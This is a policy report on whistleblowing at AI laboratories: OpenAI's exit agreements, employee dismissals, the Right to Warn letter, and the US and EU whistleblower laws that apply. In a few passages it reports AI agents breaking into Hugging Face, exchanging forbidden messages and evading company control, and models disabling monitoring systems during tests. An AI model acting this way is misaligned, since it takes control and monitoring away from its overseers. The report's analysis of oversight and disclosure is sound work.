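- Unreleased models. In 2022 Microsoft tried an early version of GPT-4 on users of its Bing search engine in India, before a safety board that it shared with OpenAI had approved the test. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described this to the New York Times in June 2024. Microsoft denied it, then confirmed it about a week later. Two members of Congress cited the test, as CapEdge reports, when they asked how OpenAI treats whistleblowers.
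- Tests that the public never hears about. After the break-in at Hugging Face, four people familiar with OpenAI's training told Reuters that the company often ran several evaluations at once, on a system it didn't monitor by default, and that staff sometimes struggled to keep up. The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control* summarises their accounts.
- Shortened schedules. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported complaints from employees that OpenAI had squeezed its safety tests of the model GPT-4o into about a week. Whistleblower Network News' *Following whistleblower disclosure senators demand answers from OpenAI* describes how five senators then wrote to the company.
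- Overruled objections. Months before the break-in, two employees emailed OpenAI's executives that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time. The New York Times saw the messages, and DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* carries its report. OpenAI told the newspaper that it takes all security concerns seriously.
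- Broken commitments. In 2023 OpenAI pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured to research on controlling future AI. Jan Leike, who co-led the team set up for this, resigned in May 2024 and complained that it had been "struggling for compute", as Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* recounts. OpenAI later replied that it had made the pledge to safety work in general and not to that team.

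More testing by outsiders wouldn't uncover most of what employees can reveal. GPT-4o would give the same answers whether OpenAI had tested it for a week or for six months, and nobody can tell from a model's behaviour that an employee objected to its release.

### Whistleblowing and its near relatives

A whistleblower is a present or former insider who reports suspected wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it. People often use the word for anyone who embarrasses a company, but there are several different things an employee might be doing:

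| Act | What the employee does | Who hears it | Does the company allow it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblowing | Reports suspected wrongdoing or danger | Someone who can act on it, inside or outside the company | Sometimes |
| Leaking | Releases confidential information, for any reason | Often a reporter, sometimes a competitor | No |
| Internal dissent | Argues against a decision | Colleagues and managers | Usually |
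| Public resignation | Leaves and explains why | Everyone | It can't stop the person leaving, but a contract may limit what they say |
| Authorised contact | Gives an evaluator information as part of the job | The evaluator | Yes, within limits |

One act can fall under several headings. The two employees who emailed OpenAI's executives were dissenting, and also blowing the whistle because they reported a danger to people who could have reduced it. Their messages later reached the New York Times, which was a leak. Whether a leak is also whistleblowing depends on the information and who receives it, so an employee who sold a model's design to a competitor would only be leaking.

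Authorised contact is the category that employees can most easily stray outside by accident. Permission to talk to an evaluator usually covers only some subjects and some means of communication, and an employee may cross a limit that nobody has written down. The company may also decide afterwards where the limit was.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 Transformer counted eight people known for their concerns about AI safety who had recently left OpenAI. Only some explained why. Kelsey Piper of the news site Vox soon reported a possible reason for the others' silence. OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement that forbade them even to mention its existence. Anyone who refused could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned.

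Kokotajlo had refused. He said he had given up his equity, about 85% of his family's wealth, to stay free to criticise the company.

Altman replied the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. He said he hadn't known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. Piper then published company documents that gave OpenAI the power to take equity back, including one that Altman had signed in April 2023. Less than a week after the first article, OpenAI was telling former employees that it would not cancel their equity and was releasing most of them from the agreements. The main exceptions were employees whose agreements also bound the company not to criticise them.

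Altman's first statement may well have been true, but a threat can work even if the company never carries it out. The promise also didn't cover access to share sales. Employees of a private company can usually turn their shares into cash only at sales that the company organises. When senators asked OpenAI to give up any power to exclude its critics from these sales, it repeated that it had never cancelled anyone's equity.

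The agreements also made silence harder to interpret. Outsiders could not tell a former employee who had signed from one who had nothing to complain about, just as they cannot tell a company that hides a bad result from one that never ran the test. They learned that the silence meant very little only through a person willing to give up a lot of money, and then a set of documents.

### The "Right to Warn" letter and the SEC complaint

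On 4 June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two people from Google DeepMind published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The Star's *Former OpenAI employees lead push to protect whistleblowers flagging artificial intelligence risks* (2024) reports its main aim, which was to let researchers raise concerns inside the company and in public without fear of retaliation. The signatories made four requests of AI companies, which The Verge Today also lists:

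1. Don't make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and don't punish such criticism by withholding money that people have earned.
2. Set up a verifiably anonymous way to report concerns to the board, to regulators and to a suitable independent organisation.
3. Let current and former employees raise concerns in public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. Don't retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

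OpenAI had already conceded much of the first request. The fourth is the most contentious because it would protect some leaks. The signatories limited it to a last resort and accepted that employees should first try a good anonymous process once one existed.

Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* objected that the group accused the company of recklessness without offering many details. That is fair, since the letter describes no specific incident that a reader could check. But the signatories were complaining that confidentiality agreements kept them from giving details, so the omission is weak evidence that they had nothing to tell. Kokotajlo did give one detail that same day, about the test in India, and it turned out to be right.

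In July 2024, whistleblowers asked the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to investigate OpenAI's non-disclosure agreements (The Express Tribune, *OpenAI whistleblowers urge SEC to probe alleged restrictive NDAs*, 2024). They alleged that the company had made employees give up their right to government whistleblower rewards and get its consent before sharing confidential information with federal authorities.

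This accusation was more serious than the one about equity because it concerned reports to the government, not just public criticism. It was also easier to check, because the SEC can demand the contracts and doesn't need to trust anonymous complainants.

### Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal

OpenAI fired two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* notes that it wasn't clear what they were accused of leaking.

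Aschenbrenner gave his account on a podcast that June. He had written a memo warning that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its secrets, and after a security incident he shared it with members of the board. He said the company gave him a warning for this. The alleged leak involved a different document, some ideas about safety and security that he had sent to three outside researchers for comments. He said he had first removed the sensitive parts, and that such sharing was normal at OpenAI. When he asked what in it was confidential, the company pointed to a line about planning for human-level AI by 2027 or 2028. He also said OpenAI told him the memo was why it fired him instead of warning him again.

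OpenAI said that the concerns Aschenbrenner had raised did not lead to his dismissal. The Free Press Journal reports that he called the document benign.

Outsiders have seen neither the document nor OpenAI's findings, so they have only the fired employee's description of what he leaked. If it is accurate, the leak was a weak reason to fire someone. Reading the document would let outsiders check whether his description is accurate, but not whether OpenAI would have fired a less troublesome employee for sending it.

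### The dismissals of October 2026

Two and a half years later, OpenAI fired three more safety employees after a leak inquiry. Researchers Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak was METR's main technical contact. Jasmine Wang was a program manager on the safety team, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026).

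The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal investigation, reprinted by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. In the months before the dismissals, Korbak and Balesni worried that newly designed models would do more of their reasoning in a form people can't read. Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. Balesni, who wrote a similar proposal with some colleagues, says he removed company secrets from it and had OpenAI's permission to discuss it with Greenblatt.

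Korbak had also objected inside OpenAI that METR wouldn't get enough access, while Mia Glaese, the vice president responsible for safety, wanted to keep the company's intellectual property from evaluators. METR's report showed that its scope was narrow, but not that OpenAI's own contact for the investigation had argued against this.

The dispute then developed as follows:

- On 1 September the news site The Information reported that GPT-6 Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the report "confused".
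- Later that month, OpenAI's security team called in the three, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. According to Balesni, the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. They found that some of the three had set their messages to him on the app Signal to disappear.
- On 1 October, about a week after the phone checks, OpenAI called them to separate meetings at the same time and fired them. It told the news agency AFP, in a statement that The Standard carries, that they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures".
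- On 8 October the three published a letter to OpenAI's board and safety committees, and each posted an account of the dismissal.
- On 9 October OpenAI published its reply. The Journal's report on the phones and the leak inquiry appeared later in the month.

Each of the three gives a different account of why they were fired. Korbak says OpenAI told him it was because of how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post that The Indian Express (2026) reproduces. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) quotes Balesni as saying that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". He took OpenAI to be implying that he had leaked company secrets.

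Wang says OpenAI told her it was because she had accessed an executive's email. According to her account in Financial Express, the company had given her that access for recruiting and never removed it, although she had asked it to. She says she opened a sensitive email by mistake and told the executive immediately.

In their letter, the three denied leaking to The Information and said their contacts with outsiders had been part of their jobs. They urged OpenAI to keep working with outside evaluators and to keep its models' reasoning open to monitoring. They also warned that former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

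OpenAI replied that its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter", and that the decision had nothing to do with safety concerns. It said it agreed with the letter's position on monitoring. It hasn't publicly said what the breach was.

| Question | The researchers | OpenAI | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did they use Signal to talk to Greenblatt? | Korbak and Balesni did | Yes, and it hadn't approved Signal | Agreed |
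| Did Wang have access to the inbox? | Yes, left over from recruiting | Yes, and the access itself wasn't the problem | Agreed, but OpenAI hasn't explained what the problem was |
| Did they share confidential information with outsiders? | No | They "mishandled" sensitive information | Disputed |
| Were the rules clear? | No, staff were still working them out during the investigation | Yes | Disputed |
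| Did OpenAI fire them for raising safety concerns? | Korbak believes so | No | Disputed |
| Who talked to The Information? | Not them, and Greenblatt denies it too | Has named nobody in public | Unknown |

The disappearing messages are weak evidence of leaking. Korbak calls the setting a basic security practice in Silicon Valley. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that 90% of leakers and 60% of innocent researchers who care about security use it. Finding it on someone's phone then multiplies the odds that they are a leaker by only 1.5. The setting also erased messages that might have cleared them.

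OpenAI's statements partly support what Korbak and Balesni say their managers told them. According to an NPR report republished by KJZZ, OpenAI said the mishandling "went beyond" the pair's work with an outside evaluator. The wording is NPR's, not OpenAI's, but it implies that this work was part of the complaint. This doesn't establish retaliation, because a manager who objects to how someone talked to METR may have a legitimate complaint about confidentiality.

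Some evidence also suggests that OpenAI did not simply punish its critics. On 10 September Balesni posted that AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. The next day Korbak wrote publicly that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy that he was allowed to say so. OpenAI apparently tolerated both posts. But employers who want to get rid of a critic often wait for a better reason than the criticism.

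The three researchers may have broken OpenAI's rules and still been fired unfairly, if OpenAI would have forgiven a quieter employee for the same thing. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* quotes a post in which Balesni raises another possibility, "a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia". Outsiders could better judge between these explanations if they could see the written policies, the permission Balesni says he had, and how OpenAI treated other employees who did the same things.

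OpenAI has a decent reason not to publish details about former employees, but that doesn't explain why, as they say, it gave them nothing in writing. This is the weakest point in the company's account, because it could have told them privately what they had mishandled.

By their own account, the three weren't really whistleblowers before their dismissal. Korbak's talks with METR were authorised contact. Balesni had authorised contact and also dissented internally, while Wang's mistake with the email was neither. OpenAI describes something closer to leaking. The letter of 8 October comes nearest to whistleblowing, because it reported a danger to the board, which could act on it.

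Members of Congress have used the word "whistleblower" more freely. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter of 29 October in which twenty House Democrats criticised OpenAI for firing three "apparent whistleblowers". They asked what the three had shared and with whom, and whether the company had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. They wanted answers by 13 November, and OpenAI doesn't appear to have published any.

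The three had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to drop METR, but OpenAI signed an agreement with METR on 16 November. However, Mowshowitz reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions of the new agreements unacceptable. Wang worries that employees will be too afraid to tell the new evaluators what is going on. This effect is harder to observe, because evaluators can't tell how many employees would otherwise have spoken to them.

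### Resigning in public

Jacob Coxon, who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that the leading laboratories were "gambling with our lives". His warning spread widely, and within days the heads of both companies had endorsed the idea of pacing AI development.

Coxon's resignation added less evidence. He told the Wall Street Journal that he had been shocked by METR's report on the Hugging Face break-in, which anyone could read. He added an insider's judgement of how serious the break-in was, and reported that some researchers thought their own products had a meaningful chance of wiping out humanity. David Robinson, who also resigned publicly, offered his judgement more than new documents.

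Such judgements deserve some weight, because people inside a laboratory see models and plans that others don't. But those who resign in protest are presumably more worried than average, and those who stay have salaries and shares that may make them less worried, so neither group is a fair sample. Leike's complaint about computing power when he resigned is more useful, because OpenAI's records could confirm or refute it.

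### Weighing what insiders say

Employees are most reliable about what they saw or heard themselves. Wang knows what her managers told her on the day they dismissed her, but she can only infer why they made the decision. Korbak can describe how he communicated with METR much more reliably than what the investigators found on other people's phones. The same limit applies to the company's account, because a spokesperson who denies retaliation may be repeating what an executive told them.

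Documents are usually better evidence than memories because others can inspect them. The documents Piper published mattered more than the complaints about equity because they made it much harder for OpenAI to present the problem as a misunderstanding. The emails about monitoring are strong evidence that two employees warned their superiors, but weaker evidence that the warnings were correct or that better monitoring would have prevented the break-in.

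Additional witnesses add evidence only if they are independent. If a witness would make a claim 80% of the time when it is true and 20% of the time when it is false, one such witness should raise an undecided reader's confidence in the claim from 50% to 80%. Two independent ones should raise it to about 94%. If the second witness only heard the story from the first, the reader's confidence should stay at 80%. According to KJZZ, over a thousand employees of AI companies signed an open letter in July 2026 calling for slower development. This shows that the opinion was common, but the signers hadn't made a thousand separate observations.

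Motive affects how far to trust an unsupported claim. Kokotajlo expected to lose most of his family's wealth by refusing to sign, so he probably meant what he said, though he could still have been wrong. People who have just lost their jobs want to clear their names, and a company under congressional scrutiny wants to look fair. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) argues that OpenAI promised to share information with evaluators and then fired people for allegedly doing so. Koch and his two co-authors say they help AI whistleblowers, which gives them relevant experience but also a side in the dispute.

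Sometimes a test or a later disclosure can confirm what an insider says. The Decoder relayed reports that OpenAI's models had shut down monitoring systems during earlier tests. By October the company had disclosed two instances in which its models disabled monitoring, according to The Hans India. These may not be the same events, but the disclosure makes the earlier claim more believable. The three researchers' main technical worry can also be partly checked, and OpenAI concedes that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. However, no test of Astra can show why the company fired the researchers.

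### The case against disclosure

The commercial objection is that the information may be very valuable to competitors. Anthropic, like OpenAI, guards the design of its models. When it gave METR nearly the same access as an employee, it told its staff not to discuss model architectures, because of the risk of leaks. But employees can raise most safety concerns without publishing a design. For example, they don't have to explain how a model works to report that nobody is monitoring a test. "Right to Warn" accepts that public criticism should protect trade secrets. Disclosure is harder when the design itself is the danger, as it may be with Astra. The employee then needs a listener who can keep a secret, such as an evaluator or a regulator, and a clear rule that allows the conversation.

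Security is a stronger objection. On 13 October the US Department of Justice announced the arrest of an OpenAI engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, whom it accuses of hiding a recording device in an executive meeting room (UA.News, *OpenAI employees warned of security gaps for years*). The charges have not yet been proved in court. A company facing this kind of threat has to investigate suspicious contacts, and investigators can't know in advance who is a spy and who is worried about safety. But employees are also the people who notice weak security. According to the same report, OpenAI staff were warning about it before ChatGPT came out in 2022, and Aschenbrenner did so later. If leak inquiries frighten such people into silence, the company becomes easier to steal from.

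Insiders also make mistakes, because each sees only part of the company. In July 2026 a person familiar with the Hugging Face break-in said that a third, poorly aligned model had taken part. OpenAI later reported that only two models were involved, and METR's figures are consistent with that. The usual reply is that a company, which has the records, can correct a false report more easily than outsiders can discover a true one. But this works only if the public believes the correction, and OpenAI has made that harder by admitting some problems only after outsiders found them.

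The last objection is that aggrieved employees choose what to reveal. Someone who loses an argument about a release date may pass on the worst email and leave out the ten that explain the decision. Laboratories also choose which tests to publish, and in both cases the remedy is to see the rest of the record. OpenAI has most of that record for the October dismissals.

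## Legal protection for AI whistleblowers

American employers can generally dismiss people for any reason that no law forbids. Whistleblower laws forbid companies from punishing an employee for reporting wrongdoing, and let her sue if they do. How well these laws protect someone at an AI laboratory depends on what she reports, whom she tells and what her job is.

### Dangers that break no law

Most whistleblower laws cover only reports of illegal acts. This is enough for a bank clerk who reports money laundering, but few laws govern how an AI laboratory must test a model or respond to a bad result. *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, by the legal research institute LawAI, describes a hypothetical company that releases a model even though its own tests show that users could easily get the model to help with a biological weapon. The release might be legal, in which case California's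 general whistleblower law wouldn't protect an employee who warned the government.

In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). OpenAI said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Because an unwise product launch isn't illegal, even a court that believed her entirely might have to ask whether she had reported a breach of the law.

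A hypothetical case shows where existing laws help. A safety researcher at a large San Francisco laboratory notices that the company tested whether its new model could help someone make a biological weapon, got a worrying result and left the test out of the system card. She tells her manager, then a regulator, then an outside evaluator such as METR, and finally a journalist.

### California's two laws

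Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, which FindLaw reproduces, protects employees who report a suspected violation of a law or regulation to a government agency, a superior, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct it. They need only "reasonable cause to believe" that their information reveals a violation, so they are still protected if they make an honest mistake. A company that retaliates owes the employee a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation, in addition to other compensation.

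The section also applies when reporting problems is part of the employee's job. Safety researchers need this protection more than most employees. Ganz and Koch (2026) point out in *AI Whistleblowing Law* that in some other states, an employer can argue that a researcher who reported a risk was merely doing her job.

Until recently the missing test would probably have fallen outside section 1102.5, because no law required the company to publish it. SB 53, in force since January 2026, changed that. According to the text in AGORA's database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), a frontier developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish, with each new frontier model, summaries of the catastrophic-risk assessments it carried out under its safety framework and their results. It also must not make materially false or misleading statements about such risks. So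 the omission may now be illegal, and section 1102.5 protects any employee who reports it, including an accountant who happened to see the results.

In its defence, the company could say that a summary needn't mention every test, or that this test was exploratory and not part of its framework. It can also redact information to protect trade secrets or public safety, though it must describe what kind of information it redacted and why. But the researcher only has to show that she had good reason to think the company broke the law.

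SB 53 also has a whistleblower chapter, which covers reports of more than illegal acts but applies to few people and few dangers. It protects only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents. The researcher qualifies, but an engineer who builds training software may not. LawAI praised an earlier draft for also covering contractors and unpaid advisers.

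If no law has been broken, the covered employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" resulting from a catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must do it in one of these ways:

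- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- by carrying out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- by evading the control of its developer or user.

The message board that OpenAI's staff noticed on 27 June 2026 shows how hard this is to apply. The agents were arguably already evading the company's control, but an employee who called the Attorney General that day would have needed reasonable cause to believe that the result could be 50 casualties or a billion dollars in damage. Two weeks later the agents broke into Hugging Face, and nobody has reported damage on that scale even from that.

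The chapter also limits who can receive a protected disclosure. A covered employee can tell the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior, or another covered employee with authority to deal with the problem. The list omits California's Office of Emergency Services, although companies must report critical safety incidents there and members of the public may. An employee who went to that office would have to rely on section 1102.5, which requires a suspected violation.

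Under SB 53, qualifying for protection is harder than winning a case. The employee has to show that her report was a contributing factor in her dismissal. The company must then prove, by "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have dismissed her anyway. A court can also block the retaliation while the case continues.

Trade secrets remain a weak point in these protections. Section 1102.5 doesn't stop an employer from acting against someone who violates the confidentiality of trade secrets, and unpublished test results could well count as trade secrets. According to LawAI, a 2016 federal law gives some immunity, but only for telling a government official or a lawyer in confidence in order to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. SB 53's own chapter has no trade-secret exception, but if the researcher reported a danger that broke no law, the federal immunity might not cover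 her, and the company could try to sue her over the disclosure.

### The European Union

The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's AI Office opened an encrypted reporting tool in November 2025, so for about eight months people could report breaches of the Act without the directive's protection. The tool lets people report breaches and answer follow-up questions anonymously.

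The directive is broader than California's laws. It covers contractors, job applicants and people who work for a company's suppliers. It also covers acts that are technically legal but defeat the purpose of the rules. Companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal channel, and whoever receives a report has to acknowledge it within seven days and normally give feedback within three months. If the employer then punishes the person who reported, it has to prove that it had another reason.

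The directive's most unusual provision protects some people who go to the press. They are protected if they reported to the authorities first and saw no appropriate action in time, if they have reasonable grounds to fear an imminent danger to the public, or if reporting to the authorities would probably bring retaliation or achieve nothing.

If the researcher worked in Paris, she would still need to find a breach of the AI Act. The Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to evaluate them and document the results for the AI Office, but not to publish a system card, so a company that described the test to the AI Office and hid it from the public might have complied. If she worked in San Francisco, she could also use the reporting tool, but she would probably have to rely on American law if her employer fired her.

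### What changes when a laboratory is listed

Some American securities law protects employees of unlisted companies. Rule 21F-17 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) forbids anyone from hindering people who want to report a possible securities violation to the SEC, including by using a confidentiality agreement. Whistleblowers can also receive between 10% and 30% of the penalties in a successful case if the penalties exceed $1 million.

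Bullock and Arnold (2025) report in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* that the SEC had awarded more than $2.2 billion to 444 whistleblowers by mid-2025. The average was about $5 million each, although a few very large awards raise that figure.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after the Enron scandal, also protects employees of listed companies. Section 806 forbids these companies to retaliate against an employee who tells a federal agency, Congress or a superior about what she reasonably believes to be shareholder fraud or a breach of SEC rules. Anthropic's staff gained this protection when the company went public in November 2026, while OpenAI's staff will not have it until their company lists.

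The researcher would have to show that the missing test mattered to investors. Her argument is good if the result would probably have delayed a model that brings in much of the company's revenue, but weaker if the danger falls entirely on other people and would never cost shareholders money.

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 offers a better remedy than Sarbanes-Oxley, double back pay, but only to people who have reported to the SEC. Someone who tells only her manager has to rely on Sarbanes-Oxley. Neither law is much use to someone who talks to a reporter. In 2011 the federal appeals court that covers California ruled against two Boeing auditors who had spoken to a newspaper, because Sarbanes-Oxley doesn't list the press as a recipient.

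### The missing test under each law

The table applies to a researcher who works on safety at a listed company. In the EU row, she works in a member state. The last row describes a bill that Congress hasn't passed.

| Law | Manager | Regulator | Outside evaluator | Journalist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, section 1102.5 | Protected if she reasonably believes the omission broke a law | Same | No | No |
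| California, SB 53 | Protected if she reasonably suspects a breach of SB 53 or a catastrophic danger | Same, for the Attorney General or a federal authority | No | No |
| Sarbanes-Oxley | Protected if she reasonably believes the company defrauded investors or broke SEC rules | Same, for a federal agency | No | No |
| Dodd-Frank | No | Protected if she tells the SEC in writing about a securities violation | No | No |
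| EU directive | Protected if she reasonably suspects a breach of the AI Act | Same | Unclear | Protected if the authorities failed to act, or in an emergency |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | Protected if she reasonably believes the company failed to respond to a serious danger | Same, and also for Congress | No | No |

In the United States, her protection ends at the third step. A federal testing body would presumably count as a government agency, but METR is a private organisation. If talking to METR is part of her job, she has the company's permission, but no statute stops the company from later deciding that she said too much. Korbak and Balesni say they lost their jobs at OpenAI over contacts of this kind.

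A whistleblower's earlier reports stay protected after she talks to a journalist, but the interview gives the company a separate reason to dismiss her. Under California's SB 53, the company would have to prove that it would have fired her for the interview alone, which may not be hard if she broke a confidentiality agreement. The journalist can't get her report from the state, because SB 53 exempts such reports from the state's public records law.

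### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced this bill on 15 May 2025 with senators from both parties, and the House has a matching one. The Senate's version is S.1792 and the House's is H.R.3460. The text of the US Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* covers present and former employees and independent contractors. They could report these things to a superior, a regulator, law enforcement or Congress:

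- a security failure that could let someone steal advanced AI technology;
- a violation of federal law connected with AI;
- a failure "to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security.

The first would cover warnings like the one Leopold Aschenbrenner says he gave about OpenAI's security, and the third would partly close the gap for dangers that break no law. Employees couldn't waive these rights by contract, and those who won their cases would get their jobs back with double back pay.

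A whistleblower would have up to six years to sue in court, but would first have to complain to the Department of Labor, under a procedure borrowed from aviation law that normally allows 90 days to file.

According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 22 groups wrote to the committee responsible for the bill to support it. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that Grassley tried in late September to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. It was still pending in early November. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce it if it hasn't passed by early January 2027. Democrats will then control both chambers, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), but the bill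 has sponsors in both parties.

### Evaluators, state law and other gaps

Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support the bill but list gaps in it. The analysis comes from a policy research group and the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that helps insiders find legal support.

The bill leaves a gap for outside evaluators because it defines an employer as someone who pays a person for work. A METR researcher who examines a model at OpenAI works for METR, which took no fee from OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation. She could be the first outsider to notice that a laboratory has reported its tests selectively, but she would have no claim against the laboratory if it retaliated. The bill would cover a consultant whom OpenAI paid directly, so an evaluator with more financial independence would get less protection.

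California Labor Code section 1102.5 gives a METR employee a little protection. It covers reports of violations by other companies as well as by her own employer, so METR couldn't fire her for reporting OpenAI to the state, but OpenAI could still stop working with METR.

Gitau and colleagues propose protecting any person or organisation that has access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement. Their main precedent is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The Department of Labor dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower cases under that law, many because the employee worked for a subsidiary rather than the listed company. Congress extended the law to subsidiaries in 2010, and the Supreme Court held in 2014 that it also covers contractors' employees.

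This change would be worth making, but it wouldn't fully solve the problem. An evaluator that wasn't invited back would struggle to prove retaliation if the laboratory had never promised a second visit.

The bill also omits violations of state law, so the researcher couldn't use her best argument in California, that the missing test broke SB 53. She would have to argue that the company had failed to respond appropriately to a danger, and the company could defend itself by pointing to almost any filter it had added. Gitau and colleagues want to delete the words about an appropriate response, because no other federal whistleblower law has them and courts could take years to settle their meaning.

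They are probably right, though they overstate the burden when they say that a whistleblower would have to establish both the danger and the inadequate response. The bill protects people who "reasonably believe" they are reporting such a failure, so a whistleblower could be wrong about the response and still be protected.

Another proposal in Congress could weaken the state laws. The House plan, described in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), would replace California's frontier safety law with federal rules for at least three years. Section 1102.5 also protects reports of federal violations, so employees might lose little if the new rules required the same disclosures. If the rules were weaker, some reports that California now protects would no longer concern anything illegal.

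Pay in equity is another problem. Engineers at Anthropic report median pay of about $557,000 a year, with 44% to 57% of it in equity. If a court counted only the cash, double back pay for a year would be about $480,000 to $620,000, roughly the total pay the engineer had lost. The bill allows other compensation, so a court could add the equity, but Gitau and colleagues want the law to include equity explicitly. They also want protection for foreign staff whose visas depend on the employer, and fines of up to 1% of worldwide revenue. At Anthropic's revenue rate in the third quarter of 2026, that would be about $680 million per violation, compared with $10,000 in California.

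### Company policies and official figures

SB 53 requires large developers to run an internal process through which safety staff can report concerns anonymously. The company must send whoever made the report monthly updates on its investigation. It must also share the reports with its officers and directors every quarter, withholding each report from anyone accused in it. The law doesn't require the company to publish its reporting policy or any results.

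OpenAI published its "Raising Concerns Policy" in October 2024, after the dispute over its exit agreements. The Future of Life Institute wrote in its summer 2025 index that OpenAI was the only company to have published its full whistleblowing policy. A year later the institute could also assess Meta's. The AI Whistleblower Initiative campaigns for all laboratories to publish theirs.

A company's whistleblowing policy shows what it has promised its staff, but outsiders would learn more from knowing how many people reported a concern, how many of the concerns proved correct, how long the company took to deal with them, and how many of the people who reported one still worked there a year later. No major laboratory appears to publish these figures.

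Official figures are nearly as scarce. The AI Office doesn't appear to have released any numbers for its tool. California's Attorney General has to publish anonymised information about employees' reports every year from 1 January 2027. A low number in the first report could mean that laboratories are behaving well, that their internal channels work or that employees are afraid to report.

SB 53 lets safety staff use the general whistleblower hotline run by California's Attorney General. According to a notice from the state's Department of Industrial Relations, the Attorney General's office refers callers to the appropriate authority. Ganz and Koch recommend that agencies have access to technical experts. Without such experts, the person who takes a call may not know what a dangerous-capability test is.

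### How wide the protection should be

A general standard such as "substantial and specific danger" might be too vague for a field in which experts disagree about almost every risk, although courts have interpreted the phrase for about three decades in cases about federal employees. Someone who believes that AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone might consider all of a laboratory's work a substantial danger. But the danger also has to be specific, and Bullock and Arnold expect that the federal bill wouldn't protect reports of highly speculative future harms.

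SB 53's thresholds aren't necessarily easier to use, even though they look more precise. An employee who sees agents exchanging forbidden messages can judge much more easily whether this is dangerous than whether it could cause a billion dollars of damage. A vaguer standard is probably better if it lets her rely on what she knows instead of guessing.

Companies have a stronger case on trade secrets. LawAI warns that a law protecting every disclosure would let a laboratory obtain a rival's secrets by hiring the rival's staff, and could help hostile governments copy dangerous capabilities. This is a good reason to restrict who may receive the information, but a weak one for restricting which dangers an employee may report to a government office that can keep the information confidential.

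It also makes disclosure to the press the hardest question. Gitau and colleagues would protect such disclosure when official channels have failed or the danger is imminent. Ganz and Koch, who also worked on that analysis, advise against this protection in a guide from the same month because it would be unprecedented in the United States. That claim is too strong, since federal employees already have some protection when they disclose information to the press. In 2015 the Supreme Court sided with Robert MacLean, an air marshal who had told a reporter about plans to remove marshals from certain flights.

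A narrower rule might avoid most of the harm. It could protect the researcher if she told a journalist that the test was missing from the system card, but not if she described the test or the model's output.

Frivolous claims are a drawback of whistleblower protection. An employee who expects to lose her job could file a report to make dismissal harder. A proposal to presume retaliation whenever a company punishes someone within 90 days of a report would make this more tempting, even though the company could rebut the presumption. Requiring employees to have a reasonable belief in what they report filters out some bad claims, and SB 53 lets companies discipline employees for unrelated conduct even while a court order protects them from retaliation. Earlier warnings are probably worth a few weak lawsuits against companies of this size.

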